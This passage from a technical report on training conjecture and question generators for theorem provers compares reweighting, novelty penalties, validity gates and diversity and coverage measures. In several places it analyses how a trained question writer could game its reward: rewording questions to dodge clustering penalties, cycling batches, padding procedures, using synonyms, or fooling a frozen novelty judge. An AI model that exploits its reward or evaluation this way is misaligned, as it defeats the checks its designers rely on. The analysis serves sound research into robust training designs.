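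Filters of this kind can also fail to distinguish between conjectures. Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, applied `exact?` and `aesop` to 20 ambitious conjectures, and all 20 passed both. They rightly describe the two tactics as probes rather than mathematical judgments, since a deep conjecture, a false one and a dull one that takes two steps to prove would all have passed.

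Using a stronger prover doesn't solve the problem, because it makes more statements trivial. In the loop of Kasaura and colleagues, a filter using o3 with 16 tries and only the definitions would have rejected 91% of the theorems the loop discovered. With the library, it would have rejected 99%, leaving 17 out of 2,123. The target theorem would probably have survived the definitions-only filter, since o3 never proved it from the definitions alone, but any false conjecture would have survived too.

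The conflict is even more direct in self-play, because a conjecture earns a difficulty reward only if the prover can prove it. A filter as strong as the prover would reject exactly the conjectures the prover could learn from, so the filter has to be weaker. Hipster has such a gap built in. It judges conjectures against an ordinary and a stronger proof method, according to the summary in *Direct cognition problem* (2026). A conjecture that only the stronger method can prove is neither trivial nor out of reach. As the prover improves, someone has to decide whether the weaker method should improve too.

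One could also run the same prover with and without the earlier theorems, as in the control run described above, and reject a conjecture only if the prover succeeds with them and fails without them. This filter would reject at least 171 of the loop's theorems. If the prover is a language model, though, it can cite the earlier theorems or imitate their proofs. Only citing them makes the new theorem a consequence of the old ones, so the filter would also have to check which theorems the accepted proof cites.

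## Training the conjecturer for variety

Discarding a conjecture does not teach the conjecturer to write a different one, but a designer can change what it writes by choosing its prompts, weighting its training examples, changing its reward or restricting the words it can use. STP uses the first two methods for formal theorems. The other two come mainly from systems that work on mathematics in ordinary language.

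### Four measures in STP

In early runs of STP, Dong and Ma found that after several rounds most of the conjectures concerned algebraic manipulation, even when the prompt contained a theorem from number theory. They attributed this partly to their training collection, Lean Workbook, which contains many inequalities. In the hand-checked sample of 20 unproved statements mentioned earlier, 12 end in an inequality.

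They also recognised the danger of rewarding each conjecture separately, so later runs use four measures:

1. Each prompt contains a proved theorem, its proof and one lemma that the proof uses. A lemma may appear in at most 0.1n prompts, where n is the number of proofs available. Without this cap, a few lemmas would turn up far too often, such as `sq_nonneg`, the fact that squares are never negative.
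2. A conjecture counts only if its accepted proof uses the lemma from the prompt.
3. The length rule described earlier removes the 20% of conjectures whose proofs are shortest for their length.
4. It weights the remaining conjectures so that together they resemble the human-written statements that the prover has not yet proved.

The lemma rule ties a conjecture to a proof technique, but one technique can produce endless variants. In an example that Dong and Ma print, the lemma is `sq_nonneg` and the seed is an inequality about three numbers that add up to 1. The conjecturer wrote another inequality for positive a, b and c with the same sum:

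a³/(ab) + b³/(bc) + c³/(ca) ≥ 1 − a² − b² − c²

The left side simplifies to a²/b + b²/c + c²/a, which is at least a + b + c = 1. Subtracting the squares on the right therefore only weakens a familiar inequality.

Some prompts contain a trivial lemma instead, which leaves the conjecturer free to choose a direction. In the printed example of this kind, a, b and c again add up to 1, and half of the conjecture is the claim

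1/(a + b + c)² + 1/(b + c + a)² + 1/(c + a + b)² ≥ 3/4.

Each denominator is 1, so this means 3 ≥ 3/4. Dong and Ma print both examples to show the format of the model's input and output, and the later steps may have removed the conjectures.

The length rule would not reliably catch such padding. Joining two similar claims with "and" roughly doubles the length of both the statement and the proof, so their ratio barely changes. The rule also removes a fifth of the conjectures whether the batch is good or bad.

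### Deriving the weights

The fourth measure uses the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. If one distribution is piles of earth and the other is holes, the distance is the least work needed to move the earth into the holes.

Here the piles are the n conjectures that passed the earlier steps, and P(x) is the weight of conjecture x. The holes are the m unproved statements, or targets, each with weight 1/m. A plan μ(x, y) specifies how much weight moves from conjecture x to target y. The cost d(x, y) of moving one unit is minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which come from averaging the current model's last layer over all the tokens of a statement. The distance is the smallest possible value of

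Σ μ(x, y) · d(x, y),

where the amounts leaving each conjecture x add up to P(x), and the amounts reaching each target y add up to 1/m.

Normally both distributions are fixed, and finding the best plan takes a lot of computation. Dong and Ma instead look for the P that makes the distance smallest, which is much easier:

1. Since P is free, the condition on the conjectures doesn't restrict the plan. It only determines P once the plan is known.
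2. The remaining conditions each concern a single target, so the best plan can deal with the targets one at a time.
3. For a single target, the cheapest choice is to take all of its 1/m from the conjecture with the lowest cost, meaning the most similar one.

The solution is therefore

P(x) = (number of targets whose nearest conjecture is x) / m.

Multiplying by n gives the training weights, which then average 1.

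Take three conjectures and four targets with these cosine similarities:

| | Target 1: inequality | Target 2: inequality | Target 3: divisibility | Target 4: matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: an inequality | **0.90** | **0.80** | 0.30 | **0.40** |
| B: A with a larger exponent | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| C: a statement about remainders | 0.35 | 0.30 | **0.70** | 0.20 |

Conjecture A is nearest to targets 1, 2 and 4, and C is nearest to target 3. P is therefore 3/4 for A, 0 for B and 1/4 for C, which gives training weights of 2.25, 0 and 0.75. The average similarity between a target and its conjecture is 0.70. If all three conjectures kept equal weights, the best plan would reach only 0.67.

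The near-copy B gets no weight, although the method never compares it with A. But if B's similarity to target 2 were 0.81 instead of 0.75, the method would assign that target to B instead of A, giving B a weight of 0.75. When there are many targets, variants can share the weight. The method also assigns target 4's weight to an inequality because no conjecture is closer, so the weights cannot show that conjectures about matrices are missing.

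### What reweighting can and cannot correct

If the embeddings separate topics well, each topic represented in the batch gets a share of the training weight that matches its share of the targets. This counteracts the effect of repeated selection described earlier.

Dong and Ma stop adding weight to a conjecture once its weight exceeds 3, because very large weights could make training unstable. This cap slows the correction. Suppose number theory accounts for 1% of the conjectures but 10% of the targets. With the cap, it gets about 3% of the training weight. If the conjecturer reproduces the mix it trains on, number theory gets about 9% in the next round and the full 10% in the one after that. If number theory had disappeared from the conjectures, its share of the weight would go to the nearest algebraic conjectures, and reweighting could not bring it back.

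The targets have their own biases. If about 60% of them are inequalities, as in the sample of 20, then about 60% of the weight goes to conjectures that resemble inequalities. The hand check also showed that many targets are unprovable. Since targets leave the set once the prover proves them, the unprovable share of the set should grow.

The comparison covers only the current round's conjectures and the current targets. A conjecturer could write the same statements in every round, and they would keep their weights as long as they remained hard for the prover. It could also use the vocabulary of several topics while reusing one proof idea. The weights affect only the conjecturer's training. The prover's data excludes exact repeats and statements with pass rates of 1/2 or more, but can include near-copies.

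One conjecture that Dong and Ma selected from the last round keeps the topic of its seed but adds little. The seed is the statement that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1, and the conjecture is that the remainder of xⁿ − 1 after division by x − 1 is at most 1. The seed already implies that this remainder is 0 for every x ≥ 2. Dong and Ma acknowledge that the bound isn't tight but suggest that the conjecture may help the model connect algebra with number theory.

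### STP's results and the missing ablation

The Lean run lasted 48 rounds and produced 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. It proved 28.5% of Lean Workbook, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier result from expert iteration. Dong and Ma estimate from their hand check that between 38.7% and 68.5% of the collection is provable, so the prover had proved a good part of the provable statements.

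Finally, they retrained the prover from its original base model, once with the proofs of generated conjectures and once without. With 128 attempts per statement, including these proofs raised the share solved from 58.3% to 61.2% on the miniF2F test set of competition-style problems, and from 17.4% to 19.5% on the ProofNet test set of university mathematics. The conjectures therefore improved the prover beyond what the training collection achieved without them, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from their variety.

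No published ablation removes the reweighting, the lemma cap or the lemma rule, and Dong and Ma do not report how the mix of topics changed. The evidence for the reweighting is that they observed drift in early runs and that a system with all four measures performed well.

For the main run, Dong and Ma added the validation problems of miniF2F and ProofNet to the training statements used as targets. After 24 rounds, they gave weight to the 128 conjectures nearest each of these problems instead of only the nearest one. The resulting prover solved 65.0% of the miniF2F test set with 3,200 attempts per problem. The closest comparison is a version trained on Lean Workbook alone, which solved 61.1%. But that version ran for only 24 rounds and had no reward for proofs that Lean checks quickly, so the targets may not account for the difference.

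### R-Zero's penalty for repetition

Studies of informal mathematics have tested variety more directly. In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the conjecturer's counterpart is a model that writes questions in ordinary language, and a solver answers them. The system has no proof assistant, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The difficulty part of the question writer's reward is the smaller of s(q) and 1 − s(q), where s(q) is the share of answers to question q that match the most common one. It peaks at 0.5, when half of the answers match.

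R-Zero then subtracts a penalty for repetition. *Learning What to Practice* (2026), which reuses the penalty, spells out the calculation. The distance between two questions is one minus their BLEU score, which measures shared runs of words. A clustering algorithm groups nearby questions, and each question pays the size of its cluster divided by the size of the batch:

r(q) = min(s(q), 1 − s(q)) − |C(q)| / B.

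The penalty would work well if the clusters matched the templates. Suppose the average difficulty reward is 0.5 for template A and 0.3 for template B. Without the penalty, training favours A until B has almost disappeared. With it, the two have the same net reward when A makes up 60% of the output and B 40%, because 0.5 − 0.6 and 0.3 − 0.4 both equal −0.1. At that point, training no longer favours either. Inverse probability scaling has a similar aim but divides the reward by an outcome's frequency instead of subtracting the frequency from it.

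However, BLEU clusters do not match templates. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, had GPT-5.6 Sol sort samples of 200 R-Zero questions by the mathematics they involve. The five largest types grew from 17% of the sample in the first round to 69% in the fifth, despite the penalty. Questions of the largest type in the fifth round fell into 22 different BLEU clusters.

Splitting one template's questions into many clusters almost cancels the penalty. If 40 questions in a batch of 100 share a template and form one cluster, each receives a penalty of 0.40. If they are spread evenly over 22 clusters, the average penalty is less than 0.02. The question writer can therefore avoid most of R-Zero's penalty by rewording one question many times. It can also repeat an entire batch later without added penalty, because R-Zero compares questions only within a batch.

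### R-Diverse and its memory

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same two failures: questions that cycle between batches, and questions that test the same skill in new wording. Its examples of the second include three versions of one question about arranging the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent. Three others ask for the smallest n such that given numbers divide n, n + 1 and n + 2, with 3, 4 and 5 in one question and 5, 7 and 11 in another.

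To stop the cycling, R-Diverse stores an embedding of every earlier question that passed its difficulty filter. For a new question, it computes the highest cosine similarity to any stored question and the average similarity to all of them. The additional penalty is

0.5 · max(0, highest − 0.5) + 0.5 · max(0, average − 0.25).

A question with a highest similarity of 0.9 and an average of 0.45 receives a penalty of 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, which is more than half of the largest possible difficulty reward. The first term discourages copies of single questions, and the second discourages returning to an area that already has many questions.

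R-Diverse compares questions by how they are solved rather than how they are worded. A code model turns each question into a short Python function that solves it, with neutral variable names and the question's numbers passed as arguments. A second model embeds the code. A "chickens and rabbits" problem and a "cars and motorcycles" problem then produce nearly the same program, because vehicles and wheels play the same role as heads and legs. The penalty within each batch also uses these embeddings.

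The solver also trains on older questions from the memory, which make up 30% of its training data, to prevent forgetting. In ablations on Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, the average score over seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 52.6 to 49.6 without the memory and to 50.5 without the comparison of code. Removing only the old questions from the solver's training lowered the average to 51.2.

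Li, He and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether each new question duplicated any of the three earlier questions closest to it by embedding. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% during training under R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% under R-Diverse. The levels are hard to interpret because the instructions told GPT-4o to count two questions as duplicates if they used the same technique, and to lean towards "duplicate" when unsure. The comparison may also favour R-Diverse, which trains its question writer to move away from stored questions in an embedding space. If the embeddings placed two real duplicates far apart, GPT-4o would never compare them.

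The improvement in benchmark scores was much smaller when the competing team reran the method. Both sets of results below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base, using each method's best round out of up to five:

| Method | Reported by Li, He and colleagues | Reported by Li, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| OCNR | – | 49.6 |
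| R-Diverse | 52.6 | 49.8 |
| R-Quest | – | 51.6 |

OCNR measures novelty by distances between the solver's internal representations of questions, and R-Quest is the second team's own method. R-Diverse led R-Zero by 3.5 points in the original study and by 0.7 in the rerun. In the original study, the lead was larger by the last round because R-Zero had fallen back to 42.9. The two evaluations were not identical, since they gave the same starting model different scores, and each team had an interest in its own method doing well.

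A question writer could satisfy R-Diverse by padding the procedure. For example, asking for the digit sum of an answer, and then for its remainder after division by 7, makes the program longer but adds little mathematics.

The comparison of code would also need to change for theorems. In R-Diverse's instructions, the example program for proving an algebraic identity simplifies the difference between the two sides and checks that the result is zero. Every identity would produce nearly the same program, even if the proofs were very different. For formal conjectures, it would be better to compare the accepted proofs.

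### A model as judge of novelty

In R-Quest, Li, Huang and colleagues use a frozen copy of the starting model, instead of embeddings, to judge whether two questions have essentially the same setup and call for the same kind of result. Questions that differ only in their numbers or wording count as duplicates, but belonging to the same field isn't enough.

Comparing all pairs would be expensive, so R-Quest compares each question with K = 8 random others from the batch. A single match reduces its difficulty reward to zero. If a fraction p of the batch has the same type, the question passes with probability of about

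(1 − p)⁸.

This is 43% when p is 10% and 6% when p is 30%. Among equally difficult questions, one from the more common type would therefore earn about a seventh as much on average. In the fifth round, the five largest types made up 24% of the questions, compared with 69% under R-Zero.

Doubling K to 16 reduced repetition further. In round four, for example, the share of the five largest types fell from 30.0% to 16.8%. But the solver scored lower in every round than it had with K = 8. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that the stricter test suppressed harder questions of familiar types, which would fit the earlier evidence that some close variants are useful. The most varied set of questions therefore isn't necessarily the best to train on.

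R-Quest also trains the solver to recognise questions that have no proper answer. Li, He and colleagues print one such question from the first round, which asks for the smallest n such that n² has twice as many divisors as n. No such n exists, because a square always has an odd number of divisors. Under R-Zero, the share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5% over five rounds.

Checking validity mattered more than checking novelty. The full system scored 51.6, compared with 51.0 without the novelty check and 50.3 without the validity check. Over ten rounds, the version without the validity check eventually collapsed, while the one without the novelty check declined only mildly and stayed above the starting model. Lean already checks validity, so adding a novelty check there would have to be justified by the smaller of these two benefits.

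R-Quest keeps no record of earlier batches, so a question writer could rotate through a set of templates. Because the judge never improves, the writer could also learn which ways of disguising a repeated question go undetected.

### Blocking random words

Vocabulary dropout involves no comparison at all. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, block a random part of the question writer's vocabulary for each batch:

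1. For every token, the program decides at random whether to keep it, with probability 0.75 or 0.85. It always keeps the tokens that the output format requires.
2. The question writer gives each blocked token a probability of exactly zero, so it has to find another way to continue.
3. The next batch gets a new random selection.

The restriction applies both while the question writer trains and while it produces questions for the solver. Because the blocked words keep changing, the question writer can't rely on one fixed sentence. Raising the sampling temperature to make its output more random did not work, because at 1.5 or above it could not fill a batch with valid questions.

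Dineen and colleagues added this to R-Zero and averaged three runs per setting. After five rounds, the solver's average scores on six benchmarks were:

| Share of vocabulary kept | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| 85% | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| 75% | 36.5 | 43.8 |

The larger model's gain of 4.4 points has a standard error of about 1.7, if the errors on the six benchmarks are independent. The stronger restriction hurt the smaller model, and it also hurt when an 8-billion-parameter model wrote questions for a 4-billion-parameter solver.

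More variety may not be the only reason for the gain. In the last round at the larger size, 1,408 of the questions written under dropout fell in the difficulty range that R-Zero uses for training, compared with 510 of those written without it. The solver therefore had nearly three times as many questions to learn from. But the question writer's own answers were correct less often with dropout (32%) than without it (38%).

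In a further test, Dineen and colleagues kept only questions whose answers another model had confirmed and trained fresh solvers on them. The solver trained on dropout questions scored 41.3 on average, compared with 38.2 for the one trained on ordinary questions. The original pairing of question writer and solver therefore can't explain the difference, but the number of questions may still explain it.

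The runs without dropout also show that a surface measure can track collapse poorly. Between the first and second rounds, the larger model's questions became much easier for the solver, and a measure of how many distinct kinds of question there were levelled off. But the BLEU-based measure of repetition stayed flat throughout.

A question writer can satisfy the restriction without changing the question by using a synonym, such as "determine" when "find" is unavailable. Without a memory of earlier output, it can also repeat a question once the original words become available again.

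This problem is worse in Lean because its symbols and theorem names often have no synonyms, so blocking them makes many statements impossible to write. If a conjecture needs 20 different tokens that have no substitutes, and each stays available with probability 0.75, the chance that all 20 are available is 0.3%. A designer could protect the essential symbols, but then the restriction would fall mostly on variable names and numbers. The conjecturer would then have to rename variables and change constants, which produces near-duplicates. Dineen and colleagues tested only questions in ordinary language.

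### Controlling the data instead of the reward

The methods so far mostly try to improve the signal that the conjecturer learns from. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, argue that which tasks enter the training data matters more. One role of their model writes Python programs with inputs, and the other predicts the outputs. A gate admits a program only if it runs successfully and gives the same output twice.

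They varied the gate and both rewards. The solver earned its reward either for the true output or for agreeing with its other attempts. The reward for the program writer depended on how often the solver matched either the true output or the output that the writer had claimed. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language whose programs always have a single, definite output. The table shows the solver's accuracy after training:

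| Solver's reward | Program writer's reward | Python, gate on | Python, gate off | Small language, gate on | Small language, gate off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| True output | Claimed output | – | 0.006 | – | 0.58 |
| Agreement | True output | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Agreement | Claimed output | 0.67 | 0.007 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the small language. Every combination of rewards improved on this with the gate, but all of them failed in Python without it. A better reward for the program writer could speed up the failure. When the solver was rewarded for agreement, a writer with access to the true outputs produced cleaner programs, and the solver learned sooner to give the same wrong answer every time.

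When the gate admitted 20% of the invalid programs, accuracy in Python was still 0.65, but at 40% it dropped to 0.004. The solver's measured reward had begun to diverge from its real accuracy when the gate admitted only 5%, so the problem appeared in the training data well before it appeared in the test results.

This is strong evidence for a strict validity check, but the check doesn't test novelty. It only compares two runs of the same program, so a program writer could pass it with endless versions of print(1 + 1), as long as each ran reliably, though a difficulty reward would discourage programs that easy.

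Lean is more like the small language than like Python. In the small language, when the solver was rewarded for true outputs, removing the validity gate did not cause a collapse, although accuracy stayed near its starting level. Lean also acts as a built-in validity gate, but conjecturers that use it have still collapsed onto templates.

The runs with a strict gate also became short of new material. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposed programs entered the data. Learning was fast for about 160 steps, continued more slowly on stored programs until about step 440, and then stopped. Loosening the gate did not help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

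A novelty test for conjectures can likewise act on either the conjecturer's reward or the solver's training data. If it affects only the reward, as in R-Quest, near-copies can still reach the training data. If it controls only the data, the conjecturer may keep writing near-copies. A designer can do both, and Pu and colleagues describe their gate as compatible with SGS's Guide, which acts through the reward. Near-copies are less dangerous than invalid programs because they don't train the solver on anything false, so a novelty gate that lets some through might waste training time without causing a sudden failure. Pu and colleagues did not test this.

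### Staying close to human mathematics

STP keeps its conjectures near statements that people wrote, while R-Zero, R-Diverse and R-Quest reward questions for being unlike one another. A reward for difference does not identify which differences matter, and strange combinations of conditions are easy to produce and can look very new. Human-written targets give the conjecturer a direction, and without them SGS's conjecturer did not help the prover.

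But matching also penalises discoveries outside the collection. If the earlier example included a fourth conjecture, about the closure of a set, with a similarity of at most 0.25 to each of the four targets, it would get no weight, because each target has a closer conjecture. This would be true even if it were the most interesting statement in the batch. If the conjecturer proposed a whole new theory, every theorem in it would be treated the same way. Under reweighting, the conjecturer learns to fill gaps between existing statements and to go beyond them only where the result still resembles a target.

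A compromise would divide the training weight, for instance giving 80% to the conjectures nearest to human targets and 20% to provable conjectures far from both the targets and everything the system has already kept. Selecting the second group would require a memory, as in R-Diverse, and a comparison of proofs, so that superficial changes are less likely to count as novel. Nobody has tested this combination on formal conjectures. Chen and Li propose a diffusion-based conjecturer that would instead look for variety in the connections between theorems.

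The right division depends on the purpose. A team that wants to prove a fixed collection of problems loses little by keeping conjectures close to them, provided enough of the problems are provable. If the system is meant to develop new mathematics, the same targets would limit the conjecturer most in areas where the collection has the fewest problems.

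## Measuring how much mathematics a generated set covers

A conjecturer that has produced 100,000 provable statements may have covered most of school algebra or only a small part of it. Distinguishing these cases requires separate measures of how many distinct conjectures there are, how evenly the output is spread over them, and how much of a specified body of mathematics lies close to them. One measure can be high while another is low. A conjecturer can keep finding rare templates while nearly all its output follows a single one, or it can spread its output evenly over a thousand templates that all concern inequalities.

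### The effective number of templates

A plain count of templates gives one with a single conjecture as much weight as one with 50,000. The effective number of templates takes the shares into account. If p(k) is the share of conjectures that come from template k, the effective number is

exp(H), where H = −Σ p(k) · log p(k).

H is the Shannon entropy of the shares. With m equally common templates, H is log m and the effective number is m. Unequal shares make the effective number smaller. In the earlier example of repeated training, the starting shares of 20%, 40% and 40% give 2.87 effective templates. After ten rounds, the shares of 96.6%, 3.4% and almost 0% give about 1.16.

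Ecologists use the same formula to count species. It belongs to a family called the Hill numbers, whose members differ in how much weight they give to rare species:

| Hill number | At the start | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of templates | 3 | 3 |
| exp(H) | 2.87 | 1.16 |
| 1 / (sum of squared shares) | 2.78 | 1.07 |
| 1 / (largest share) | 2.50 | 1.03 |

Despite the collapse, a plain count of templates would still be three in a large enough sample, because about one conjecture in 30,000 comes from the third template.

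Entropy is informative only if it is computed over templates rather than texts. The entropy of the texts is the entropy of the templates plus the average entropy of the texts within a template. If a conjecturer writes 10,000 equally likely instances of one template, its effective number of texts is 10,000. If another writes ten instances of each of 100 templates, all equally likely, its effective number is 1,000. By this measure the first conjecturer looks ten times as varied as the second, even though it has collapsed to a single template.

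Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, found a related problem in models that solve mathematics problems. Ranking their six training methods by average next-token entropy, the usual training statistic, did not give the same order as ranking them by accuracy. One method drove entropy almost to zero, yet the smaller of their two models still solved 61% of a standard test set with that method. They therefore also group correct solutions by strategy, compute exp(H) over the strategies, and divide it by the starting model's value. They call this ratio retention, and in the three-template example it is 1.16/2.87, or 40%.

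### The Vendi score

Counting templates requires a rule that assigns each conjecture to exactly one template. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) replaces this rule with a similarity function, which scores two items anywhere from unrelated to identical.

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of the n conjectures and put the results in an n × n matrix K. Each conjecture has similarity 1 to itself.
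2. Compute the eigenvalues of K/n. For a suitable similarity function none is negative, and they always add up to 1.
3. Treat the eigenvalues as shares and take exp(H).

If the similarity is 1 within a template and 0 between templates, the nonzero eigenvalues are the templates' shares of the set, and the Vendi score equals the effective number of templates. For two conjectures with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so the score falls from 2 to 1 as s rises from 0 to 1. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to the other Hill numbers.

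The result depends heavily on the similarity function. The table compares the theorem about unions of alpha-open sets with a copy with renamed variables and with the theorem about intersections.

| Similarity function | Union theorem and renamed copy | Union and intersection theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 3-grams | 2.00 | 1.53 |
| Shared 3-grams, with standard variable names | 1.00 | 1.53 |
| 1 if `exact?` proves one from the other, otherwise 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

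With raw text, the copy adds more to the score than the new theorem does.

The error grows with the size of the set. Any two statements of the form n + 0 = n have a 3-gram similarity of 0.2. A thousand of them have a Vendi score of about 412, and ten thousand have a score of about 2,600. If the program replaces the numbers with blanks first, both scores are 1. A conjecturer could therefore raise a text-based Vendi score without limit using a single template.

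A similarity based on proofs avoids this but can make the formula undefined. Suppose A and B are duplicates, and so are B and C, but A and C are not. If duplicates have similarity 1 and other pairs have similarity 0, one eigenvalue of K/3 is (1 − √2)/3, which is negative and has no real logarithm. The gradient comparison in *CompassPlay* doesn't have this problem, because cosines between vectors never produce negative eigenvalues. It would count conjectures as similar if training on their proofs moved the prover in similar directions. *CompassPlay* uses the cosines only as a reward, so it is unknown how well they would measure variety.

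Computing time generally grows with the cube of n, which rules out an exact score for STP's 3.6 million conjectures. If the similarity is an inner product of embeddings, the time grows only in proportion to n.

The average distance between pairs is a simpler alternative, but it hardly rises when a fairly varied set becomes more varied. With m equally common and unrelated templates, two random conjectures come from different templates with probability 1 − 1/m. Doubling m from 2 to 4 raises this probability from 0.50 to 0.75, while doubling it from 100 to 200 raises it only from 0.990 to 0.995.

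In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 diversity measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied the number of topics, their evenness and the distance between them, one at a time, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. No measure responded to only one of the three. The average rank correlation was 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for the best measure, which builds a graph from the embeddings. Several measures beat the most widely used one, the average distance between pairs, whose weaknesses also changed with the embedding model. With one model it tracked neither the number of topics nor their evenness well, and with another it tracked evenness well but not the number.

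A rise in one of these scores therefore doesn't show what changed. The tests used English sentences, so embeddings of Lean statements could behave differently.

### Estimating what the conjecturer has yet to write

A sample may miss templates that the conjecturer would produce if it continued. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next conjecture comes from an unseen template is

(number of templates that occur exactly once) / (number of conjectures in the sample).

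If 50 templates occur exactly once among 1,000 conjectures, the estimated probability that the next conjecture will use an unseen template is 50/1,000, or 5%. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), I. J. Good published the formula in 1953 and credited the idea largely to Alan Turing, whose own justification is lost.

The estimate's average value is exactly right for a sample of n − 1 draws. A template with probability p occurs exactly once in n draws with probability n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives p·(1 − p)^(n−1), the chance that the first n − 1 draws miss the template and the last one hits it. Summing this over all templates gives the estimate's average value, which is also the chance that the last draw is new. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews a guarantee for individual samples, in which the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving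 it takes four times as many conjectures.

Related formulas estimate how many templates are missing. The Chao1 estimator uses the number of templates that occur once and the number that occur twice. If 50 occur once and 25 occur twice, it estimates that 50²/(2 × 25) = 50 templates remain unseen. The Good–Toulmin estimator predicts how many new templates a further batch would contain. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that it performs well as long as the new batch is no larger than the first, but can become unstable beyond that.

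The estimate again depends on what counts as the same. Among 1,000 different statements of the form n + 0 = n, each text occurs once, so the estimate is 100%. Blanking the numbers leaves one template that occurs 1,000 times. No template then occurs exactly once, so the estimate is 0%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes a milder form of this effect. It groups model outputs by syntax, which counts paraphrases as different and so overstates how much is still new. It therefore treats its estimates as upper bounds.

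The formula also assumes that every draw comes from the same distribution. A conjecturer changes during training, so the sample has to come from one saved version of the model, with prompts drawn at random.

A low estimate can mean that the sample already includes a wide range of templates or that the conjecturer now uses only a few. In the three-template example, a sample of 1,000 conjectures taken after ten rounds would probably contain both of the larger templates, leaving a 0.003% chance that the next conjecture uses a new one. The estimate depends only on what the conjecturer tends to write, so it cannot measure how much mathematics the conjecturer leaves out.

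### Coverage of a reference set

Finding such gaps requires a list of what the conjectures should reach. For a reference set R, a distance d and a limit ε, define

coverage(ε) = the share of statements y in R with d(x, y) ≤ ε for at least one conjecture x.

The earlier example of STP's weights had three conjectures and four targets. The similarities between the targets and their nearest conjectures were 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40. Taking the distance as one minus the similarity gives:

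| Limit ε | Targets covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | one inequality | 25% |
| 0.25 | both inequalities | 50% |
| 0.35 | both inequalities and the divisibility statement | 75% |
| 0.65 | all four, including the statement about matrices | 100% |

Any limit between 0.30 and 0.60 shows the lack of conjectures about matrices, which the weights could not. Removing conjecture B, the near-copy, would change none of these results. A coverage figure means little without its limit, so it is better to report coverage at several limits.

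A single distance limit may also be too strict for some areas and too loose for others. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) sets a separate limit for each reference item, equal to the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. A statement in a crowded area therefore needs a closer match than an isolated statement does.

Coverage counts one conjecture near a reference statement as much as a thousand, so a conjecturer with 99.9% of its output in one template can reach full coverage with a few stray conjectures elsewhere. Larger samples cover more, so two conjecturers have to be compared at the same sample size. The reference statements also have to stay out of the prompts, because copying them is the easiest way to cover them. The copying version of *CompassPlay*, for example, would score very well if its prompts contained the reference statements.

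Embeddings can also place a strict inequality next to a non-strict one, as an earlier example showed. A deductive measure of coverage would count a reference statement only if a prover can prove it within a budget using the conjectures, but not without them. Kasaura and colleagues used `exact?` to apply the first half of this test to a single target theorem. Running the test on a large reference set would take far more computing time.

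*Position* (2025) reports that all the metrics it tested for the quality and diversity of generative models failed many simple sanity checks. Before trusting a coverage measure, a designer can test it on sets for which the correct result is known, for example by deleting every conjecture about number theory from a set and checking that only the measured coverage of number theory falls.

### Choosing the reference

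Mathlib is the most obvious reference for Lean because it spans many areas. But its contributors add what they need, including many small lemmas that later proofs cite. A conjecturer could cover many of these lemmas without coming close to any major theorem. Language models have also usually seen Mathlib in training, so high coverage may partly reflect memorization.

Competition sets are easier to interpret because their problems are similar in style and level, but they leave out most of university mathematics and contain many inequalities. *CompassPlay* reports "cumulative coverage" for one such set, the 3,323 targets of SGS, defined as the share of targets that the prover has solved at least once. This differs from coverage as defined here because it measures the prover rather than the conjectures.

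A third choice is to use a subject classification. The Mathematics Subject Classification, which journals use to sort papers, has 63 top-level areas. A designer could label each conjecture with an area and count how many areas occur, or give every area equal weight in the coverage figure. If a reference set has 90 statements in algebra and 10 in topology, and the conjectures cover all of the algebra and none of the topology, coverage is 90% by statement but 50% by area. Areas are broad, however, so a single trivial statement, such as that the empty set is open, would count as covering topology.

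The common objection that none of these references is neutral is mathematically correct, because no uniform distribution exists over infinitely many statements. Equal probabilities would add up to zero or infinity instead of one. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, make the same point about sets of strings, where an error rate has no meaning until someone picks a distribution. Limiting the length of the statements makes the set finite, but most of its members would be close to the maximum length and of no interest.

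Coverage can still be measured against a specific reference, such as Mathlib's number theory or last year's olympiad problems, even though the objection rules out a single figure for mathematics as a whole. If one conjecturer covers more than another on several very different references, the comparison depends less on the choice of reference.

### Valid and new for ever

A branch of learning theory explains precisely how output can be correct and never repeat, yet cover almost nothing. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed a model called language generation in the limit in 2024. In this model, a language is an infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks a language from a known list and reveals its members one by one. From some point on, the algorithm must output only members that have not yet appeared. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, for any such list, an algorithm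 can do this.

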